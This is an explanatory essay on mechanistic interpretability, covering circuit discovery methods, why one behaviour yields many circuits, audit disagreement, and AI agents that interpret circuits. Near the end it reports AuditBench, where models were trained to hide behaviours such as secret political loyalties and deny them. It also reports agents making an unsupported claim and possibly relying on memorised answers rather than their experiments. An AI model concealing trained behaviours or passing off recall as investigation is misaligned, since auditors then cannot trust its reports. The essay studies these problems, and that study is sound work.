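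The third kind of guarantee concerns size. A search that removes one part at a time can stop too early. In a simplified version of one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, three parts output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network combines them with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Removing any single part changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though the first alone would be enough. Chomsky's 1951 grammar was a "local maximum" in the same sense.

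Hadad and colleagues also compute a lower limit on the size of any circuit that meets their guarantees. In some runs, the circuit they found was exactly that size. If "best" means smallest, this amounts to a decision procedure in Chomsky's sense, with a proof that no better candidate exists. The proof holds only for the chosen regions and tolerance, and it doesn't explain what any part of the circuit does.

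### What a person fixes before the search

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts and a metric, then choose the parts of the model to study, and then do the patching. ACDC automates the third step. People still make the choices in the first two steps, and each choice affects the result.

| Choice | Options for Mary and John | Consequence |
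|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Choosing the right name | The search ignores the parts' other uses |
| Parts | Heads and MLPs, neurons, or features | The circuit can contain nothing else |
| Prompts | Sentences with two names, one repeated | Other wordings may use other parts |
| Corrupted prompts | A third name, or the names exchanged | Only what differs between prompts can have an effect |
| Type of ablation | Corrupted value, average or zero | A part may matter under one and not another |
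| Metric | Mary's lead, or KL divergence | Determines whether heads that favour "John" count |
| Threshold or size | 0.05, or the top 200 connections | Sets how much the circuit leaves out |

A less obvious effect of the corrupted prompt is that the search drops activations that are much the same on both prompts, since patching them changes little. For example, GPT-2 must somehow represent that a person's name should come after "gave a drink to". This is equally true when Sally is the giver, so the relevant activations will be much the same on both prompts.

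Conmy and colleagues showed how much the type of ablation can matter by testing ACDC on two tiny networks built to carry out known algorithms. It did badly with corrupted values, but with zeros it recovered the correct circuit perfectly at any threshold. Researchers can't run this check on a language model because they don't know the correct circuit in advance. Conmy and colleagues say that researchers repeat the whole process with different prompts or parts until they are satisfied. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit depends on all these choices as well as on the network, and that small changes in the choices can lead to very different circuits.

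The search also returns parts without interpretations. ACDC might return a connection from head 11 in layer 4 to a later head, but people had to work out that this head detects repeated words. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this lack of interpretations the main drawback of automatic methods. Harris was in the same position when he had isolated the Cherokee morpheme *n* but did not yet know what it meant. Attribution graphs start from features that may already have labels, but any errors in those labels carry over into the account of the circuit. Some researchers now use agents to automate the interpretation too.

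### What intervention adds

The linguists could experiment too, by changing a word in a sentence and asking an informant about the result. But they couldn't keep the sentence the same and change one step in how the informant processed it. Interpretability researchers can change any activation in a network, observe the effect, and repeat the test as often as they like with everything else unchanged.

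Automated circuit discovery weakens Chomsky's doubt that a practical, mechanical method could get from data to an analysis. A linguist had to think up the units and rules of a grammar, whereas a network comes with a finite list of connections to test. ACDC needs roughly one test per connection, and attribution patching needs only a few runs in total. Both methods take a network and some prompts and return a circuit, so they have the form of a discovery procedure, even though the circuit they return can be bad.

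Intervention also helps with the problem that many grammars fit the same corpus. Two proposed circuits may give the same answers on every ordinary prompt but imply different results when a researcher patches a particular head. Researchers can therefore investigate directly whether a structure exists in the network, which distributional analysis did not do for speakers. They do have to choose interventions carefully, because setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. Hanna and colleagues note that this can break the model even when the ablated part is unimportant.

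Chomsky's objection that a mechanical procedure does not justify its own results still applies. Attribution patching produced unfaithful circuits for subject-verb agreement even though it was carried out correctly, and the researchers discovered the failure only by evaluating the circuits.

His argument from "took" also still applies. Sorting pieces of sound never yields "take + past", and a circuit search likewise can only select from the parts it is given. If several heads together carry the information that "John" has already appeared twice, the search may return all of them, but it has no single unit for that information. Replacement features are meant to supply better units, and their quality depends on how well the transcoder was trained.

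Intervention also doesn't settle what counts as a simple analysis, because a circuit's size depends on the choice of parts, much as a grammar's length depends on the notation. The circuit for years after 1517 has 68 connections if the parts are attention heads and MLPs, but the same computation could involve thousands if the parts were individual neurons. Sizes can therefore be compared only between circuits made of the same parts.

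## Why one behaviour yields many circuits

Chao (1934) argued in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* that linguists can often reduce the same sounds to phonemes in several ways, none of which is simply the correct one. In Mandarin, for example, the consonants spelled *j*, *q* and *x* in pinyin occur only before sounds like the "ee" in "see" or the French "u". Three other groups of consonants, one including *s*, one *h* and one *sh*, never occur there. By the test of complementary distribution, a linguist could treat *x* as a form of *s*, *h* or *sh*, or as a phoneme of its own.

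Chao preferred to put *j*, *q* and *x* with the group that includes *h* and *k*, partly because of a word game described in Lu's *Mandarin fricatives redux* (2013). Players turn *ma* into *mai-ka*, but they turn *ling* into *lyai-jing*, with a *j* where the pattern would give a *k*. Other linguists have put the three sounds with the *s* group or treated them as separate phonemes. Chao did not think his preference made these alternatives wrong, and called solutions "good or bad for various purposes".

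In his 1952 review of Harris's *Methods*, Fred Householder named two attitudes towards this freedom. "God's truth" linguists believe that a language has a structure for them to find, while "hocus-pocus" linguists believe that they impose one on the data. The contrast oversimplifies, but it applies to circuits too. Anyone who announces the circuit for a behaviour, as if there were only one, takes the God's truth view. That view seems more plausible for a network than for a language, because researchers can read every number in a network. But a circuit leaves out most of those numbers, and there may be many equally good ways to choose which ones to keep.

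### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues found their conflicting explanations in networks small enough to check completely. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. It has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. The researchers tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that still gave the right answers.

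They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. To read a neuron as a gate, a researcher has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The invented activations below allow two readings.

| Inputs | Activation | Reading with a cut at 0.3 | Reading with a cut at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
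| **Gate** | | **OR** | **AND** |

The rest of the circuit rules out some readings, since the gates have to compute XOR together, but an average of 535.8 per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the neurons. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for a 1 followed by a 0, or a 0 followed by a 1. For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers looked for neurons that could carry its intermediate results. They copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were using that algorithm. In total, 159 placements of intermediate results in neurons passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

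Intervention can sometimes separate two circuits that give the same answers, but it did not separate these 159 placements. The researchers could check every circuit in this network and still ended up with thousands of explanations, so this is not the problem of search time that worried Chomsky. Only a stricter standard, not a faster computer, would reduce the number of explanations.

The standard for circuits was fairly lenient, since a circuit had to give the right answer but did not have to reproduce the network's exact output. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that contribute nothing. The patching test was more demanding but still did not identify a single algorithm.

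When Méloux and colleagues widened each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because each task then had fewer spare neurons, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not check the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

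### New prompts and new settings

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2, so researchers repeat the search under different conditions and compare the results. They usually measure overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or a third.

In their later study of variance, Méloux and colleagues first measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small by actually patching them. The effect of a typical connection varied from one prompt to the next by about half its average size. With attribution patching, which estimates these effects quickly, the variation was often larger than the average. A search that averages these effects over a limited set of prompts and keeps the top connections can easily select different ones when the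 prompts change.

The researchers ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to see how much the resulting circuit changes. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Disagreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Draw again from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
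| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 15% |

Drawing prompts with repeats leaves out about 37% of the originals each time, so the first row shows what can happen with too little data. Two circuits of 200 connections with an overlap of 0.56 share about 144 connections. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it leaves out the subject-verb agreement task.

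Changing the method can matter more than changing the prompts. On the task about years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another gave one of 28. Their outputs differed from the model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts, but their overlap was 0.086, which works out at three shared connections. Instability matters less on the Mary and John task, where the circuits' outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, which makes them all too inaccurate to rely on.

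Méloux and colleagues distinguish such instability from the problem in the XOR network. Circuits may vary because the data are limited or the estimates are poor, and better methods could reduce that variation. But if several explanations meet the standard equally well, more data will not help to choose between them. Unstable results are consistent with this second problem but do not prove it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that anyone reporting a circuit resample the data at least 100 times and call the circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative.

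### Would two auditors agree?

European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file compatible documentation. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task, varying seven choices in the analysis, including the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the rule for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation.

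The plan had 18,480 combinations. One search option crashed every time, which left 15,840, and in 8,279 of those no circuit met the required standard. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 results into a claim about which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and how many parts of the network were involved (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different claims:

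$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that lead to claim $c$. The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, which 41% of the combinations led to, was that the behaviour was distributed and depended mainly on early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it was sparse and depended mainly on late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

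Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 lay entirely inside a circuit of 10,000, their overlap would be only 0.1%, and pairs of these sizes make up 18% of the total. An analyst's claim also includes the circuit's size. One who reports the ten strongest connections and another who reports ten thousand may be describing the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

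Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size. The claims about them differed in 27.46% of pairs, compared with 42.30% for random circuits, so the searches did find something about the network. But 27% is still high for an audit, and that figure barely changed when the claims also left out size and named only the layers. Requiring all analysts to use the same metric would only reduce the overall figure from 73.2% to 59.4%, and standardising any other choice would help much less.

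A possible defence is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whom Mahale cites, found cases of this. If that were true here, the circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Their results matched on 60% of prompts, but nearly all of this agreement would be expected by chance given their overall accuracy. After correcting for chance, the agreement score was 0.015, where 1 is perfect. The low score counts against the defence, although it also reflects the poor quality of many circuits. Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, so the smallest circuits did about as well as guessing between the two names. A careful auditor might reject the smallest circuits, and auditors who did so would probably disagree less.

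### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration published in 2026 by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", the villain. After they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability stayed at 0.91.

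The demonstration shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether other neurons could do the same. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, which is few enough to test them all.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of the selected neurons also held on new questions. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found neurons that help the model identify capitals. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the model's preference.

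Both results are correct, because the two interventions test different things. The neurons' activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on a question about France and 2.4 on one about Sweden. Setting it to zero changes it by 2.5, which may disrupt anything that depends on its usual level. Swapping in the value from Sweden changes it by only 0.1. Zeroing shows that the model's answer depends on the neuron being active. Swapping shows that the neuron probably doesn't encode which country the question is about, since its value is nearly the same for both. A researcher who used only zeros might label the neuron "capital of France", while one who used only swaps might leave it out of the circuit.

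The second experiment was closer to Goodfire's. The models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires identifying Simba and then Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neuron activations from the simpler question about who the main character is into the longer question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

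The whole group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. Yavuz determined this from the scores of the two answers and did not check it against generated text.

These subsets need not represent rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and addition alone can produce many sufficient subsets. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1.1. Any three of them can then change the answer, and there are 220 ways to choose three. Calling each set of three a separate explanation would be misleading, because all 12 neurons contribute the same amount and the answer changes whenever their total effect passes 3.

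This would also explain why confident answers had fewer alternatives. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original lead was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. The results also cover only the selected 12 neurons, and some others might be able to change the answer too.

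### Usefulness and simplicity

One response is that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Chao took a similar view of phonemes, and it works well for many purposes. In many of Yavuz's cases, someone who only wants to reverse the model's preference between two answers can use either of two disjoint sets of neurons.

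But the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while researchers have compared rival circuits only on particular prompts and interventions, so the circuits may disagree elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one sentence and used it to encourage a plural verb in another, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb. Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. That is a good reply to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour, but not to an auditor who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answers.

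Researchers can also choose between explanations by simplicity, but this did not single one out in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. Linguists had the same difficulty. In *"Non-uniqueness" Dies Hard*, Fu (1982) applied newer measures of simplicity to the Mandarin consonants and concluded that Chao's problem remained unsolved.

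One reason is that simplifying one part of an analysis often complicates another. Duanmu's *From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* illustrates this with ten syllables: pa, ta, ka, ha, sa, pha, tha, kha, tsa and tsha. If a linguist splits "tsh" into *t*, *s* and *h*, and splits the other combinations the same way, six phonemes are enough, but a syllable can begin with up to three consonants. If each combination is a single consonant, there are eleven phonemes, but every syllable has just one consonant and one vowel. Choosing larger parts for a circuit involves a similar trade-off, since each part is then harder to describe.

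Duanmu still thinks linguists can find a best solution if they agree on a wider set of criteria, such as which syllables rhyme and which combinations of sounds never occur. Duanmu prefers an analysis of the Chinese dialect of Chengdu with 39 consonants to one with 12, because it accounts for syllables better. This analysis also removes Chao's puzzle. If the "y" sound after *x* is part of the consonant, the Chengdu words for "angel", "three" and "cold" differ only in their first consonants, and *x*, *s* and *h* are separate phonemes. This is a reasonable case, but it depends on how the linguist divides the syllable and weighs each criterion.

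Lu looked for new evidence instead. Twenty Mandarin speakers listened to sounds that changed gradually from *s* to *x* or from *f* to *s*. They distinguished *s* from *x* much as they distinguished *s* from *f*, and *s* and *f* are certainly separate phonemes. In another test, they rated *s* and *x* as less similar than Korean speakers did. In Korean, the two are forms of one sound. These results count against grouping *x* with *s*, although they don't test Chao's preferred grouping with *h*. Interpretability researchers can also look for new evidence by finding an intervention under which two circuits should behave differently. This will work for some pairs, but perhaps not for all, since the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed a test of that kind.

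### Looking for a stable core

If many circuits are possible, researchers can look for the parts that most of them share. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs. The method prunes one graph with several combinations of thresholds and gives each connection a score:

$$s(e)=\frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{\text{number of pruned graphs}}$$

Connections that survive at every threshold form the core. Those that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. The thresholds need to differ in more than strictness, because if each graph contained all the connections of the next stricter one, the core would be the strictest graph. Parekh avoids this by using some settings that keep few features but many connections, and others that keep many features but few connections.

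In tests on short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the cores were about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined. To check that a core mattered, Parekh patched its features with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as patching every feature in the combined graphs did. Patching the same number of random features moved it 20% as far. The core therefore contains important features but misses much of the effect. The method varies only how a single graph is pruned, and a different transcoder or prompt could lead to a different core.

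Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vary the data and add a mathematical guarantee. In their standard setup for images, they delete each example with a probability of 0.6, search for a circuit in what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a part almost always appears, they include it in the final circuit. If it almost never appears, they exclude it. Otherwise, the method makes no decision and leaves the part out. The decisions it does make will stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

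$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

examples, where $p$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ is the required level of consistency. With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one example. To cover five, $p$ would have to be about 0.89, so each search would have only about a ninth of the data. Large datasets make this possible, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes.

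On the Mary and John task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary EAP-IG circuit and had 58% fewer connections. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The image results need more caution, because the test for a crocodile circuit used only pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. A circuit that recognises pictures the model gets wrong may be useful, but it does not explain why the model gets them wrong.

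The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the search method. A stable circuit can also still be incorrect, just as a rule that cuts every word into groups of three letters is perfectly stable but does not reliably find the words' meaningful parts.

Both methods could also leave out something essential. Suppose either of two attention heads can copy the name "Mary", and each search keeps one of them more or less at random, so each head appears about half the time. A strict consensus contains neither, and certification leaves both undecided, although the network needs at least one. Reporting the contingent parts alongside the core would reveal the problem, but someone would still have to work out that the two heads are alternatives.

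Wu and colleagues try to make the search more stable with conductance-based attribution, their refinement of EAP-IG. They proved that it ranks a network's branches by their real effects when those effects are additive, whereas integrated gradients can misrank them. When they ran the method on four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from a larger collection, the resulting circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were about as faithful.

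Different sentence patterns still produced different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual sentences about subject-verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases in the table above is much higher, but those circuits came from whole datasets, and the paraphrases did not include this task. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts on which the model uses the same circuit. Researchers could then more easily speak of one circuit per task, but they would have to discover the tasks as well as the circuits.

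This variation between phrasings is compatible with the God's truth view. If GPT-2 handles two sentence patterns differently, a search that returns two circuits has found a fact about GPT-2, and a consensus circuit that keeps only their common parts would hide that fact. Researchers therefore need to know why circuits differ before they combine them.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from toy networks and language models with fewer than three billion parameters, and it does not clearly show whether the problem will be better or worse in larger models. The number of explanations grew with the size of the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2. But the XOR networks had fewer explanations when they learned several tasks, and large language models learn many. Yavuz's results suggest that alternatives are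 less common when a model is confident, which might also favour larger models on easy questions. Mahale plans to repeat the audit experiment, but on Pythia-160M, another small model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

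## Agents that analyse circuits and the human judgment they borrow

Once researchers have a circuit, they usually work out what its parts do by trying prompts, reading the results and revising their guesses. Haklay and colleagues built an agent to do this, then examined how far its good scores could be trusted.

### How the agent studies one head

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. Researchers give it one part of a known circuit, such as head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, together with 20 prompts and the position in the sentence to examine. The agent has four tools. The first shows which earlier words the head attends to. The second, the logit lens, applies the network's final step directly to the head's output to show which next words that output makes more likely. The third patches the head and measures how the predictions change. The fourth numbers the words in a prompt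 so that the agent can specify positions when it uses the other tools.

The agent starts from attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In one prompt, Gregory is giving something to Joseph, and the head puts 81% of its attention on "Joseph". The agent wrote five hypotheses about this pattern, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever is not acting, and that it favours the name that came first. It then designed sentences to tell these apart. "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" tests whether the pattern depends on an act of giving, and other sentences reversed the names or added a third person. After each set of results, the agent writes another three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments, until it submits a final description. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part.

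The agent concluded that the head finds the person who isn't performing the action and makes that person's name more likely as the next word. The published account is similar, and calls the head a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name into the prediction. The agent also claimed that specialising in human recipients "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments supported this claim.

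In a second step, Claude reads the descriptions and groups the parts that seem to do the same job, without running more experiments. It groups the parts at each position in the sentence separately, because the heads in a published group usually act at the same position. This is sensible, but it provides part of the answer in advance. In the Mary and John circuit, the heads that copy information from the previous word act near the start of the sentence and the name movers act at the end, so separating the parts by position already rules out putting them in the same group.

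### Marking the agent against published accounts

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained.

| Task | Model | Parts | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| A year later than 1732 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| The last letter of "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
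| The colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in box F | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

As the judge, GPT-5 reads each description and picks the published role that fits best. The first score is the share of parts for which it picks the right role. The second is calculated the same way from the descriptions of whole groups. The third compares the agent's groups directly with the experts', without the judge. Suppose the experts' groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. When the groups are paired to match as many parts as possible, only C is left unmatched, so the score is 4/5.

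The agent made 6,382 tool calls. Its scores were fairly high, although its accounts usually differed in some way from the published ones. But when the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results for ten prompts and asked for a description in a single pass, it did about as well. They regard the agent's ability to test and refine its hypotheses as an advantage that the scores don't reflect. The fixed results may already have been enough to choose between a handful of roles, and the extra experiments may have added little.

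A high score on the task about years may mean even less. All four MLPs have one published role and all eight heads have the other, so anyone who can tell MLPs from heads can sort them perfectly without knowing what any of them does.

### Wrong answers and remembered ones

The published accounts can also be wrong, or at least too simple. One describes a head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

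The label still has some basis. A passage usually has many earlier tokens, so 42% is far more than chance. The original account was also about sentences like the one with Mary and John. Part of the disagreement is about how often a head has to do something before a label fits, and further measurements can't settle that.

The account of the box task has a more serious problem. It lists 40 heads that are supposed to fetch the object in the right box, but in a test on 500 examples, only 12 of them attended most to that object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. Both the agent and the single-pass system had described several of these heads differently from the paper, so some of their correct descriptions may have been marked wrong.

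An agent can also get a good score from memory. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any tools or results. The answer they quote put 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups and made two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. Such recall is easy to miss, because Claude's output during the analysis never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. Claude did not recognise the circuit for the box task, but given one example sentence, it still guessed roughly how the circuit works.

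To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed noise into the results:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The agent receives the real results at $\alpha=0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha=1$. On the Mary and John task, accuracy fell substantially only when $\alpha$ was above 0.7. The agent may have relied on memory under moderate noise, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name, and shuffling moves that 0.8 to a random word. At $\alpha=0.7$, the name keeps about 0.24 and the random word gets 0.56. If the random word differs across ten prompts, the name is still the only word that stands out in all of them.

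The drop in accuracy at high noise shows that the agent was not simply reciting the paper. But memory may still have played a part. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so if it obeyed, shuffled results would mislead it even if it knew the right answer. Repeating the test on a circuit that the model can't have read about would help show whether memory contributed. If accuracy fell at much lower noise there, memory would be the more likely explanation for the Mary and John result.

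### Exchanging the heads' weights

Haklay and colleagues also looked for a test that needs no published answer. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the network. The researchers therefore define the distance between two heads as

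$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the network's predictions move when the two heads exchange that set of weights.

A good grouping puts heads close to the others in their own group and far from the rest. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

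$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$ scores 0.6. If the two distances are swapped, it scores −0.6. The table shows averages over all the heads in a circuit.

| Task | Experts | Agent | Single pass | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
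| Colours | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

On the GPT-2 circuit, the experts' groups are clearly better than the agent's, which are clearly better than random ones. Some of the agent's lead over the random groups may come from the positions the researchers supplied. The random groups were the same sizes as the systems' groups, but Haklay and colleagues do not mention keeping heads from different positions apart. Comparing the agent's groups with random groups formed within each position would show how much the agent contributed.

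The researchers group two heads together if either can take the other's place, much as Harris did with words. Like his classes, the groups come without meanings, so swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the previous-token heads would not change the score. The test can therefore help choose the best of several groupings, but it can't check the agent's descriptions of the groups. On the colour task, even the published groups score only 0.02, so either the test misses something there or those heads don't form three distinct groups.

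### Circuits with planted answers

Researchers can avoid doubtful or remembered answers by building networks whose workings they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers made from short programs. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". A compiler turns it into a network in which an MLP detects each "x" and an attention head computes the fraction. Further training then makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step in the same component.

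The agent HyVE observes part of a network, forms a hypothesis about it and tests the hypothesis by intervening, with up to three attempts. It then assigns the part one of five roles, describes the part, and infers what task the whole network performs. Two judge models graded the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and the researchers kept the lower of the two grades.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role | Description quality | Correct task | Code that ran |
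|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role scores should be compared with a simple baseline that labels every attention part an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper". The networks contain 43 attention parts and 120 MLPs, and exactly 43 parts have the role "aggregator" or "router", so these are probably the attention parts. If so, the baseline would be right 64% of the time. Claude's 79% is well above that, but Qwen's 67% is only three points above it.

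The three stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's tests were less thorough, though its code nearly always ran.

Even when the answer is known, a correct result doesn't show that an agent investigated the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the tasks as often as HyVE did with the same model, but was worse at identifying the roles of individual parts. It intervened in the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

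Another test of HyVE used a natural circuit, the one Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper describing that circuit came out after the models' training data ended, so there was less concern that they were recalling its findings. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. Gemini, which had done best at describing the planted circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a part affected the answer. One circuit with ten parts is a small sample, but the result suggests that success on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

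*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can search 131,072 SAE features for the one that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The researchers run the same tests on the agent's choice and on a feature that experts chose, so an agent could score higher than the experts. On separating the concept from similar text, the best of ten agents scored 92.9 and the human choices 98.9. On pushing the network's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the human choices 57.8. Tan and colleagues found that the agents designed useful comparisons but often misread the results.

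Other researchers plant behaviours in a model instead of circuits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and not to admit to them. Interpretability tools helped their investigating agent in some cases, but it did best with tools that did not look inside the model, so it worked more like a linguist questioning an informant. *Pando* (2026) points out that hidden information often comes out if an investigator can ask enough questions, so it limits the number of questions and plants a known decision rule for the investigator to find. It is unclear whether results from any planted behaviour apply to behaviours that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges.

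### Finding something new

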